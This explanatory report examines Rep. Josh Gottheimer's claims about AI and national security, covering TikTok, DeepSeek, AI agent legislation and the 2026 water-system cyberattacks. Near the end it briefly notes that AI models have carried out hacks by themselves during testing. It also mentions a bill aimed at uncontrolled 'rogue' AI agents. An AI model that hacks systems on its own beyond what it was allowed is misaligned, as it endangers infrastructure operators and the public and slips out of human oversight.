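# Josh Gottheimer on AI as a national-security threat

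## Gottheimer's role on the House Intelligence Committee and his view of AI

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has represented New Jersey's Fifth District in the US House of Representatives since January 2017. He sits on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies and receives classified briefings from them, and is the senior Democrat on its subcommittee for the National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity. Since December 2025 he has been one of three co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on artificial intelligence. According to his office's biography, he also sits on the Financial Services Committee and its subcommittee for digital assets, financial technology and AI.

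Gottheimer's warnings about technology and national security at first focused on Chinese apps, especially TikTok. By 2026 he was also warning about cyberattacks on water and power systems and the dangers of the most capable American AI models.

### A seat in the minority

Gottheimer announced on February 1, 2023 that Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had appointed him to the House Intelligence Committee. Fox (2023), in *Gottheimer gets Intelligence Committee seat*, noted that the Republican speaker, Kevin McCarthy, had removed two other Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, from the committee. By March 6, 2024, Gottheimer was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of its NSA and Cyber Subcommittee. Jeffries reappointed him to the full committee on January 17, 2025, and Insider NJ's *Gottheimer Reappointed to House Permanent Select Committee on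 Intelligence* reported soon afterwards that he would keep the subcommittee post.

The committee dates from 1977. Its *House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence Adopts 119th Congress Rules* (2025) gives its task as "to oversee all aspects of the U.S. Intelligence Community". It reviews the agencies' budgets and programs and drafts the House version of the yearly intelligence authorization act, which sets their funding levels and much of their policy. Gottheimer's subcommittee oversees the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government systems. The NSA also runs an AI Security Center, so the subcommittee's oversight covers the theft of AI technology as well as foreign hacking.

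As a ranking member, Gottheimer mostly has the power to ask. He can question witnesses, request briefings and write to the heads of agencies. At the committee's hearing on worldwide threats in March 2026, he pressed intelligence chiefs about Iran, the closing of the Strait of Hormuz and antisemitic attacks. *Gottheimer Questions Intelligence Leaders at Worldwide Threats Hearing* (2026), his office's account of that session, does not mention AI, which is one of several subjects he works on. He can also sponsor bills, as any member can, and offer amendments when the committee writes the authorization act. Amendments are important because Congress passes an intelligence authorization in most years, and a proposal that would fail as a separate bill can pass as part of it.

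Gottheimer cannot call a hearing, put a bill to a committee vote or issue a subpoena by himself. Those decisions lie with the chair and the majority, and Democrats have been in the minority throughout his time on the committee. They hold 11 of its 25 seats in the Congress that began in January 2025, going by the list in *Leader Jeffries Announces Appointments to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025), from Rep. Hakeem Jeffries's office, and the total in EBSCO's *United States House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*. A committee's rules may require the chair to consult the ranking member, or get that member's agreement, before certain actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*.

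Gottheimer works with a Republican on nearly everything he gets done. He and Republican Elise Stefanik of New York led the committee's review of the 9/11 Commission's reforms, and the review ended in August 2026 with 20 joint recommendations. They include a call for the agencies to adopt AI tools themselves, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Co-Chair of the Bipartisan Intelligence Committee 9/11 Review Task Force* (2026). His main AI security bills also have Republican partners, but that has not been enough to make them law. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) observed in September 2026 that AI bills in general had gained little traction in that session of Congress.

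### The Democratic commission on AI

Jeffries launched the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on December 9, 2025. Its co-chairs are Gottheimer, Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member of the science committee, and Frank Pallone, the ranking member of the energy and commerce committee, are ex officio co-chairs. In *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, 2025), Jeffries complained that Republicans had abandoned the previous Congress's bipartisan AI task force. The commission was to build expertise through 2026. Congress had spent much of the year debating AI with little Democratic input, according to Fox's *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI* (2025).

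The commission is a party body with no power to subpoena anyone or send a bill to the House floor. *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release from his office, leaves the word "Democratic" out of the commission's name, as do several of his later releases, so a reader could easily mistake it for a body of the whole House. The commission can draft the party's AI agenda, brief its members and meet outside experts. The co-chairs spent two days meeting outside experts in the San Francisco Bay Area in the spring of 2026, a trip that his office's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026) describes as fact-finding.

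On June 4, 2026, the three co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected a draft AI law by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) complains that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", but names no provision that the co-chairs would change. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) took the episode as a sign that the party was split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation. It also described the commission as the panel choosing AI policies for Democrats to take up if they won the House in the midterm elections. That prospect gave the co-chairs' views more weight than the commission's formal powers alone would.

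### What he believes, and how it has widened

Gottheimer considers China the chief "foreign adversary", a term US law applies to a few governments, including those of Russia and Iran. He says Chinese apps collect data on Americans and feed them propaganda. The press release on his appointment to the commission includes that charge against DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of a popular chatbot.

Gottheimer also argues that AI greatly reduces the work needed for an attack. He told a hearing in July 2026 that the September 11 plot had needed years of planning, training camps and dozens of people, and that "AI is collapsing all of that", according to his office's *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026). Three weeks later, in a speech at the water tanks in Park Ridge, New Jersey, he was more careful, saying, "AI didn't create this threat, but it is accelerating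 it." That claim is easier to defend, because hackers were breaking into utilities well before the current models existed, and he listed several such cases in the same speech.

He is still enthusiastic about AI. In December 2025, he called its potential "boundless" in a release that included an unsourced forecast that AI would raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. He has backed bills to set up AI test labs at financial regulators and to promote liquid cooling in data centers. In his view, the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI while keeping the technology from being stolen or misused.

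His emphasis has moved a good deal since he joined the committee:

- February 2023: Gottheimer takes his committee seat. His statement, as Fox quoted it, speaks of fighting terror and mentions neither China nor AI.
- March 2024: He helps introduce the bill that would force TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up the app or lose access to American app stores. His office's *Gottheimer Helps Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans From TikTok* (2024) presents the app as a tool of the Chinese government.
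- June 2025: He joins three colleagues behind the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, under which the NSA would write guidance on protecting American AI from theft. His office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) names China as the likely thief.
- December 2025: He becomes a co-chair of the Democratic commission.
- June 2, 2026: The White House issues an order for voluntary government review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) he answers that the order "lacks real teeth" and that developers must share dangerous models with the government before release.
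- June 26, 2026: He and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, introduce the Cloud Security Act. It concerns Chinese customers who rent time on advanced chips that export controls forbid them to buy.
- August 2026: After attacks on water systems in New Jersey and at least a dozen other states, he announces the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would give operators of critical infrastructure (systems such as water, power and ports, whose failure would endanger the public) free use of the strongest AI models.
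- September 2026: With Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, he introduces the Stop Rogue AI Act. Its subject is AI agents, systems that take actions on computers by themselves.

Gottheimer has consistently included China among his concerns, but his view of where the danger lies has changed. In 2024 he focused on a foreign company's product, and in 2025 on a foreign government stealing an American one. By June 2026 he was worried about what anyone could do with an American model, and he named cyberattacks and new bioweapons. The agents bill goes further, since an agent can do damage on a network without any foreign government's involvement. Events contributed to this change in his views. His June statement refers to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose hacking abilities led Anthropic to work with the government. The agents bill followed what Axios called OpenAI's hack of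 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### How much weight his statements can bear

House rules bar members of the Intelligence Committee from disclosing classified information on their own judgment, even if it would settle an argument. In June 2026 Gottheimer defended Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant for each target. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on FISA 702 Vote* (2026), he says he sees "every day" how the program thwarts threats to Americans. He used nearly the same words about AI in December 2025, saying "I see every day just how quickly the landscape is shifting," and outsiders cannot check either claim.

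Gottheimer's committee seat makes it more likely that he has grounds for such a claim, but doesn't guarantee it, so a claim without public evidence is best left open. His access has limits. Federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed, but a president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, who don't include subcommittee ranking members. Secret information can also mislead when officials choose which parts to show. His office's *Rep. Gottheimer, House Intelligence Committee Democrats Warn Against Weaponizing Declassified Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 letter about the 2020 election in which he and the committee's other Democrats made this complaint.

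Fewer of his AI claims fall into that class than one might expect. In his office's *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (2026), he linked that year's water attacks to Iran by citing "public reporting" and government advisories, which anyone can look up. By contrast, the June 2025 release asserts that "there is evidence" that DeepSeek illegally used distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, to copy American systems, but does not identify that evidence.

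His staff write press releases to persuade, and their wording tends to overstate his claims. In the headings of the TikTok release, they call the app a "Disinformation Machine" under the control of the Chinese government, while Gottheimer himself is quoted as saying that Beijing "has the ability to control" what a generation of Americans sees. Ownership records and Chinese law might prove that ability, but proving that Beijing has used it takes evidence of an actual order or an altered feed. His office also overstated his role in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, writing that he "introduced" it. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI* lists Darin LaHood, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, as the sponsor and Gottheimer as one of three original cosponsors.

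The provisions of a bill are firmer evidence of his position, because they commit him to specific measures. In his office's release on the Stop Rogue AI Act, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), he promises to put "humans back in the driver's seat". The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes technical standards, publish guidance on finding, identifying and controlling agents. Axios reported that NIST would have a year to do this and that most organizations could ignore the guidance, though federal contractors would face pressure to comply. Palo Alto Networks, a security company quoted in the release as a supporter, calls the bill the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, which is a more accurate name.

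The same gap appears within a single document about the Cloud Security Act. His office's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) says the bill would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily. A few lines later, Moolenaar describes a very different bill, one that would require the companies to verify their users' identities.

Gottheimer's bills don't include everything he wants. In June 2026, he demanded in a statement that developers share dangerous models before release, with legislation still to follow. That demand was much stricter than his September bill, which lets most companies choose whether to follow its standards. He isn't contradicting himself, because the demand applies to those who build models and the bill to those who run agents on their networks. But he had called a purely voluntary framework the "Wild West", and three months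 later he backed standards that are largely voluntary.

Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) reported that Gottheimer owns up to tens of millions of dollars' worth of stock in technology giants that want to stop states from regulating AI. The following month, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that advocacy groups had complained to Jeffries about the co-chairs' ties to the industry. One would expect someone with these holdings to criticize Chinese competitors more harshly than American firms. His call for compulsory sharing of dangerous models doesn't fit that pattern, but the AI Cyber Defense Act fits it better, since it would pay for utilities to use American companies' models. His financial interests are a reason to look for evidence on TikTok or a water plant from people with less at stake, though they don't make his factual claims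 false.

Much of that evidence is public. For the apps, it includes analyses of their code, companies' admissions about who has seen user data, and court filings. These can show what an app sends and where, but seldom who reads it. His claims about cyberattacks and influence operations (covert campaigns by a state to shape opinion in another country) can be compared with reports of actual incidents from victims, security firms, spy agencies, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. A report may show that hackers took over a town's pumps without showing that AI helped them. For frontier models, the evidence consists of tests of what the models can do and disclosures by the companies that build them. Those companies decide much of what the public sees.

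## Chinese apps: what code analysis, company admissions and court records show

Gottheimer says China's government can get hold of TikTok users' data and steer what they watch. The video app had more than 170 million American users when Congress acted against it in 2024. The public evidence that China can get the data is strong, but the evidence that it has done so is not as strong. The US government admitted in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated what TikTok shows users in the United States. In 2025 Gottheimer made the data claim about the chatbot DeepSeek as well, but his wording went further than what researchers had found.

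### His campaign against TikTok

On March 6, 2023, about a month after joining the Intelligence Committee, Gottheimer stood outside the Bergen County Justice Center in Hackensack and called for a law that would let the president ban TikTok or force its sale. Michael Geraghty, the director of New Jersey's cybersecurity agency, was with him. The date comes from NJ Spotlight News' *Gottheimer calls for ban on TikTok* (2023).

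WRNJ Radio's *Gottheimer announces federal action against Chinese-owned TikTok* lists Gottheimer's evidence against the app. TikTok confirmed in 2022 that employees in China could access Americans' data remotely. The Federal Trade Commission fined the company in 2019 for collecting children's data without their parents' consent. Chinese law obliges ByteDance to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work." Gottheimer concluded from this law that TikTok was "basically bought and paid for by the Chinese government," a stronger claim than a duty to cooperate supports. He also cited a 13-year-old constituent whose account was hacked, but he did not link the hacker to China. New Jersey 101.5 quoted him as saying that the Chinese were "building lengthy data files on millions of children" and could use the app to feed them communist propaganda.

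Gottheimer and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican on the same committee, then wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to put ByteDance on its Entity List, which would have blocked transfers of American software to the company, according to National Review's *Crenshaw, Gottheimer Urge Commerce Department to Block TikTok from Transferring U.S. Data*. On November 8, 2023, Gottheimer and Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland asking him to make TikTok register as a foreign agent, a status for people and companies that work in the United States on another country's behalf. O'Dwyer's (2023) quoted their charge of a "clear pattern of operating in the US to spy on the American people." Straight Arrow News' *Lawmakers ask DOJ to force TikTok to register as foreign agent* quoted Gottheimer as saying, "It's clear that China is using TikTok as a propaganda machine."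 The article also covered the STOP HATE Act, a bill on online extremism that he announced alongside the letter.

Registration would have put TikTok's ties to China on the public record without changing its ownership. Three months later, the Justice Department still had not sought registration, and the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into why, according to the committee's *Comer Opens Probe into DOJ's Failure to Enforce FARA Requirements* (2024).

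The bill that Gottheimer helped introduce in March 2024 was mainly the work of Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House's China committee. The House passed it 352 to 65 a week later, and the Senate approved it 79 to 18 in April as part of a larger package. ByteDance had until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. A sale would count only if it ended every "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that picks each user's videos.

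### Can China obtain the data?

Some of the best evidence came from TikTok itself. When it challenged the law, its witnesses stressed how closely the American app was tied to ByteDance, to argue that a sale was impossible. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, used those statements against the company when it upheld the law in December 2024. TikTok's witnesses also acknowledged that ByteDance would keep access to some protected data on American users even under the security agreement TikTok had offered the government. The judges also cited former employees, who had disclosed that TikTok staff shared American user data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access.

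The court pointed to a 2015 Chinese law that requires companies to support the security authorities, and a 2017 Chinese law that requires them to give the government full access to their data.

TikTok collects a large amount of data, including keystroke patterns, browsing history and approximate location. It can read a phone's contact list if the user agrees, and the list may hold names, photos, job titles and notes on people who have never installed the app. TikTok replied that contact access was optional and that it anonymized the results.

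In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok's better argument was that Beijing was unlikely to demand the data because it had more efficient ways to get such information. The government's own evidence gives some support to this, since Chinese hackers had already taken personnel files from the federal government and financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency. But a state that has gone to such lengths to build files on Americans is unlikely to refuse another source. The justices accepted the government's prediction that China might use TikTok this way, calling it a reasonable inference "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance" to get the data.

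That finding is about risk, and judges give the government wide latitude on national security. It doesn't establish that anyone in the Chinese government has read an American's TikTok data. The nearest thing to evidence of that is a list of press reports that a House committee compiled in 2024. They include a report that Chinese agents had inspected TikTok's internal platform, and another that ByteDance employees had used the app's data to monitor particular Americans' locations. The appeals court mentioned the list but said its decision did not depend on it. So Gottheimer was right about access from China and about Chinese law, but the public record lacks the proof of official use needed to support his claim in Hackensack that Beijing was "using TikTok to steal from our children and families."

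### Does China steer what Americans see?

The government acknowledged in the appeals court that it lacked specific intelligence showing that China had coerced TikTok, or was coercing it, into manipulating content in the United States. In his 2023 "propaganda machine" remark, Gottheimer claimed something the government could not show a year later. His March 2024 remark about China's ability to coerce TikTok in this way fits the evidence much better.

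There is decent evidence that China could manipulate content on TikTok. According to the government, ByteDance and TikTok's global arm had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand, and the judges found it striking that TikTok never directly denied manipulating content on Chinese orders. In 2022, ByteDance's Beijing office had a Communist Party committee of at least 138 members, headed by the company's chief editor. ByteDance employees, some of them in China, wrote the code for TikTok's recommendation engine. The court thought proof of interference might be missing because China had not interfered yet or because the government could not detect it.

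Outsiders have tried to infer manipulation from the videos on TikTok. In a letter that cites Gottheimer's request to Garland, the House Oversight Committee (2024) pointed to how little there was on the app about the Hong Kong protests. That scarcity is suggestive, but it could also be because users posted little about the protests. Telling manipulation apart from a lack of posts would require access to the ranking system.

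The appeals court accepted data collection and covert content manipulation as independent reasons for the law. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, relying only on data collection. It found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, and it did not decide the manipulation argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad the Court left that argument undecided, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion." The justices also set aside the government's classified evidence, so they accepted Gottheimer's better-supported claim, the one about data collection, on public evidence.

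### The objections to a TikTok ban

Free-speech critics focused mainly on the threat of manipulation. *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, on Eric Goldman's blog, called the danger conjectural, and Reason disputed the appeals court's description of the threat as well substantiated. The appeals court answered that the law restricts who controls the app, not its content. It said a new owner could show exactly the same videos, and Americans could still watch Chinese propaganda if they liked. That answer is fair in principle, but if no buyer could be found in time, 170 million people would lose the app whatever the law's purpose. The Supreme Court conceded that such a ban would burden their speech in a "non-trivial way" but held that the interest in protecting their data justified the burden.

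TikTok also complained that Congress had singled it out while other apps could collect just as much. The justices replied that Congress may address a problem one part at a time, and that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control set it apart. They added that a law aimed at any other company would need its own inquiry, so the ruling does not by itself justify banning other Chinese apps.

The objection that has held up best came from Gillian Diebold, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation. She argued in ITIF's *US Congress Investigates TikTok 'China Information Leakage,' Top Testimony* (2023) that Congress should legislate on online privacy and safety in general "instead of banning apps one by one." The government's court filings support her argument. They describe China buying large data sets as well as stealing them, and a general law could reduce the data available to buy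 or steal. Congress passed a companion law in 2024 that limits data brokers' sales to foreign adversaries. But privacy laws and app bans address different risks. Even a strict privacy law would not cancel ByteDance's duties under Chinese law, and American officials told the court they could neither trust the company's promises nor monitor whether it kept them.

### DeepSeek: what the code showed

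DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States in January 2025. On February 5, the Associated Press report *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) described what Feroot Security, a Canadian company, had found on the chatbot's website.

Feroot began with the login page, which loads a script that its programmers had heavily scrambled to make it hard to read. Ivan Tsarynny, Feroot's chief executive, used AI software to decode parts of it, according to Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile*. The decoded script appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device, a common practice called fingerprinting. It also contained links to the identity-checking systems of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that US regulators had barred from the American market in 2019. AP then asked two academic security experts,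 Calgary's Joel Reardon and Berkeley's Serge Egelman, to check the code, and both confirmed the links.

Feroot and the two academics tested logins in North America and saw no data go to China Mobile, though they could not rule out transfers for other users. Reardon thought the code was probably used for some users or some ways of logging in. It could simply be a login option for China Mobile's own customers, but Tsarynny found it hard to believe that the link was accidental. The analysis covered only the website, not the phone app. Tsarynny (2025) wrote in *Security Concerns Rise as DeepSeek's Chatbot Infrastructure Links to China Mobile* that the code "could potentially send" login information, but Silicon UK's headline left out the "could."

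Gottheimer also described data theft as something already happening, not just possible. "Now, we have deeply disturbing evidence that they are using DeepSeek to steal" Americans' sensitive data, he said on February 6, calling it "a five alarm national security fire," in Rep. Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025). A few lines earlier, his staff more carefully described a "capability to share user data with China Mobile." He does not seem to have been relying on classified information. In an interview published the next day, he told Confino (2025), in *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has 'tried many, many' times*, that he had requested a classified briefing to learn what DeepSeek might already have collected.

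Other examiners soon found more problems, most of them involving poor security. NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security tests of mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones. The app had switched off Apple's built-in protection against unencrypted traffic and sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so anyone on the network could read or alter it. Where the app did encrypt data, it used an outdated method with the key written into the code. It also sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud service that ByteDance built. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting that service or also sharing the data with ByteDance. NowSecure noted that many apps track phones in similar ways.

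Pieces of device data can reveal more when combined. NowSecure gave the example of two people asking the same question about nanoparticles. One is apparently a student, and the other is using a tablet on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, which would make the second person a far more interesting target for a spy.

Governments said less about the code. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 because it found the company's answers about privacy "totally insufficient," a complaint about disclosure. The House's China committee accused DeepSeek in a report of funneling Americans' data to the Chinese government and, separately, of using stolen American technology. Asked about the report in May, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, told Axios (2025) that DeepSeek "actually acknowledges storing Americans' data in China." The claim that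 data is stored in China is weaker than the claim that it is sent to the government, but it is the best evidence anyone has against the app, and it comes from DeepSeek's own privacy policy. An official who typed a draft contract into the chatbot would be putting it on servers under Chinese law, with or without the China Mobile code. Gottheimer had good reason to want the app off government phones, and he could have argued for that without alleging theft.

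All of this concerns the service DeepSeek runs. The company also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with suitable computers can download. If an agency runs a copy on its own server, questions stay there unless the agency's software sends them elsewhere. NowSecure recommended doing this or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft, but warned that the model's built-in censorship would remain unless someone altered the model.

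### From a bill to two narrower bans

Gottheimer and LaHood wrote the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act to cover the whole federal workforce. *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (Brown, 2025) reports that the bill would have banned DeepSeek, and any AI application from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from government-owned devices, with exceptions for national security and research. A similar ban on TikTok was already in force.

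In March 2025 Gottheimer and LaHood wrote to governors asking for state bans on DeepSeek, which Virginia, Texas and New York already had. The text on LaHood's website repeats most of the February release almost word for word, but it accurately describes the evidence as showing that the Chinese Communist Party "could use" DeepSeek to steal data.

On June 4, 2025, Gottheimer wrote to President Trump, who had twice delayed enforcing the TikTok law. He asked Trump to end the delays and questioned why the administration had not banned DeepSeek. Edwards, in *Lawmakers urge President Trump to take action on TikTok, DeepSeek*, called the letter's six signers bipartisan, but all were Democrats. In the letter, which Axios (2025) reported the next day, the members also responded to the complaint that Chinese companies were being singled out. They wrote that American platforms deserve scrutiny too, but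 are subject to American law.

Congress then put two DeepSeek bans into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The texts are in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it covers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (bill) | Federal employees, on government devices | DeepSeek and High-Flyer's AI applications | National security and research |
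| Section 6604 (law) | Intelligence agencies and their contractors, on national security systems | The DeepSeek application and any successor application or service | National security and research |
| Section 1532 (law) | The Defense Department, and contractors working on its contracts | Any AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed, or that comes from firms High-Flyer owns, funds or supports | Case-by-case waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical work |

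Section 1532 is tougher than Gottheimer's bill in one respect. It covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, so a defense contractor can't get around it by downloading the weights and running them privately for a Pentagon job. Section 6604 refers to an application or service, so it is less clear whether it covers a privately run copy.

Neither section applies to civilian departments outside the intelligence community. Under these provisions, an Agriculture Department employee may still use DeepSeek's app at work, and the department may run the model on its own servers, unless the department's own rules or some other order forbids it. Members of the House Select Committee on the CCP had asked the White House for a broader restriction, a change to federal purchasing rules that would stop agencies from buying AI built on Chinese models, according to the committee.

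Naming one company also leaves out its rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1532 as a general ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But for companies other than DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the section itself only requires the secretary of defense to consider a ban.

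### TikTok's new owners

TikTok moved its American operations into a joint venture in January 2026, ending the delays that Gottheimer had protested. ByteDance kept just under 20%, while the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati fund, took 15% each (Fortune, 2026). The company promised "comprehensive data protections" and "algorithm security" (Huamani, 2026). According to Fortune, the arrangement closely resembled Project Texas, TikTok's earlier plan to wall off American data, which had failed to satisfy Washington; the main change was in ownership.

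Gottheimer was satisfied enough with the transfer to turn to other complaints. In April 2026 he wrote to Adam Presser, the venture's chief executive, about children who lie about their age. In passing, he called the transfer "a meaningful step towards securing Americans' data" and a protection against Chinese propaganda, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Stefanik, Suozzi Urge TikTok to Strengthen Age Verification Protections for Minors* (2026). He did not mention the algorithm, although the law he had helped introduce forbids cooperation with ByteDance on it.

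ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the 2024 law, argued in a letter of May 29 that Congress had meant to end this kind of tie, and that Trump had approved it anyway by declaring the deal a qualified divestiture. Markey also questioned the safeguards (Sen. Markey's office, 2026). The venture had promised to review the source code, which ran to an estimated two billion lines, but a Justice Department official had told the appeals court in 2024 that a review would take three years. A reviewer might also fail to tell a malicious change from a commercial one. The venture had also promised to retrain the algorithm on American data, but had not explained which parts or when.

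The license is also relevant to Gottheimer's claim about data. In the Supreme Court case, the government said that ByteDance used American users' data to train the algorithm in China and had declined to stop. Markey asked Presser what data, if any, would still flow back to ByteDance, and how often.

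## Cyberattacks and disinformation: what incident reports and intelligence assessments show

Gottheimer told the July 2026 hearing that AI was "collapsing" the planning and manpower needed for an attack like September 11 and that it let "a small cell or a hostile government move at machine speed." His office said he wanted the country to defend its grid, water systems and ports, and to counter foreign disinformation. US agencies have since reported that hackers use AI to write tools against industrial equipment, which supports part of his claim. The public accounts of that summer's attacks on New Jersey's water systems contain no evidence that AI was involved. Foreign governments used AI for disinformation during the 2024 election, but it doesn't seem to have transformed their operations.

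### Does AI replace planning and people?

The earlier attacks on utilities that Gottheimer described in his Park Ridge speech, which his office published, are a fairer comparison for hacking than September 11. Hijackers have to board the planes, while a small team could break into a utility long before chatbots existed. Russia cut power to 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015. An attack in 2023 made operators in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, temporarily halt pumping, and in 2024 attackers turned on pumps in Muleshoe, Texas, until a tank overflowed. He did not attribute any of these attacks to AI. He also cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that spent nine months inside a small Massachusetts utility. By his account, the group was waiting for the right time to sabotage the utility, so faster tools would not have shortened the wait.

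The best evidence for his claim came out a month after the hearing. On August 19, NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against American sites with Siemens industrial controllers. These are small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quoted the agencies' view that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools. Security experts gave a similar account in Sabin (2026), *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. Hackers might once have needed to obtain a controller or study its manuals. AI saves them much of that work, but they still break in through the same weaknesses.

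The agencies thought the hackers were probably doing reconnaissance for later attacks, but did not say who they were. Brian Proctor, whose company Frenos tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that this was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take few resources. Siemens said it had not detected more attacks than usual or any previously unknown flaws in its products, according to Fox Business' *US warns of active cyber threat targeting critical infrastructure*. Siemens has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement is compatible with the warning, because the agencies described hackers scouting for targets and exploiting known flaws.

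Musheno (2026) writes in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the water attacks were "months in the making." That is faster than the planning for September 11 but far slower than machine speed. Gottheimer's larger claim could still come true, since Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that AI models have carried out hacks by themselves during testing. For now, the evidence fits what he said at Park Ridge, that AI is accelerating an existing threat, better than what he said at the hearing.

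### The 2026 attacks on water systems

By Gottheimer's account, the attacks started in Minnesota in late July, when hackers hit about thirty water systems within 48 hours. By early August, utilities in at least a dozen states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

Two of the targets were the water departments of the City of Cape May and the Borough of Woodbine, both in Cape May County, New Jersey. State investigators found that both had vulnerable control systems exposed to the internet. Operators temporarily lost some of their ability to monitor and manage the systems remotely, so staff ran them by hand, and customers had safe water throughout, according to WOND's *2 New Jersey municipal water systems targeted in cyberattacks* (2026), an ABC report. Local officials also said the hack had not affected the safety of the drinking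 water, ABC7 New York reported in *Cape May, Woodbine targeted in New Jersey water system hack* (2026).

The effects were worse in Braham, Minnesota, which shut down its well and treatment plant for several hours, and in Clayton County, Georgia, which briefly told residents to boil their water. In early August, ABC reported that nobody appeared to have fallen ill. On August 25, Sabin still described the disruption as limited.

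At Park Ridge, Gottheimer asked his audience to imagine a major city without running water or power, and said that this "almost happened to Jersey families." The state's findings don't support that. Two municipal systems temporarily lost remote control, and the attack did not reach the power supply, as he acknowledged later in the speech. His warning that families could have lost their water or hydrants could have run dry is better supported, because Braham's shutdown shows that such attacks can stop a plant.

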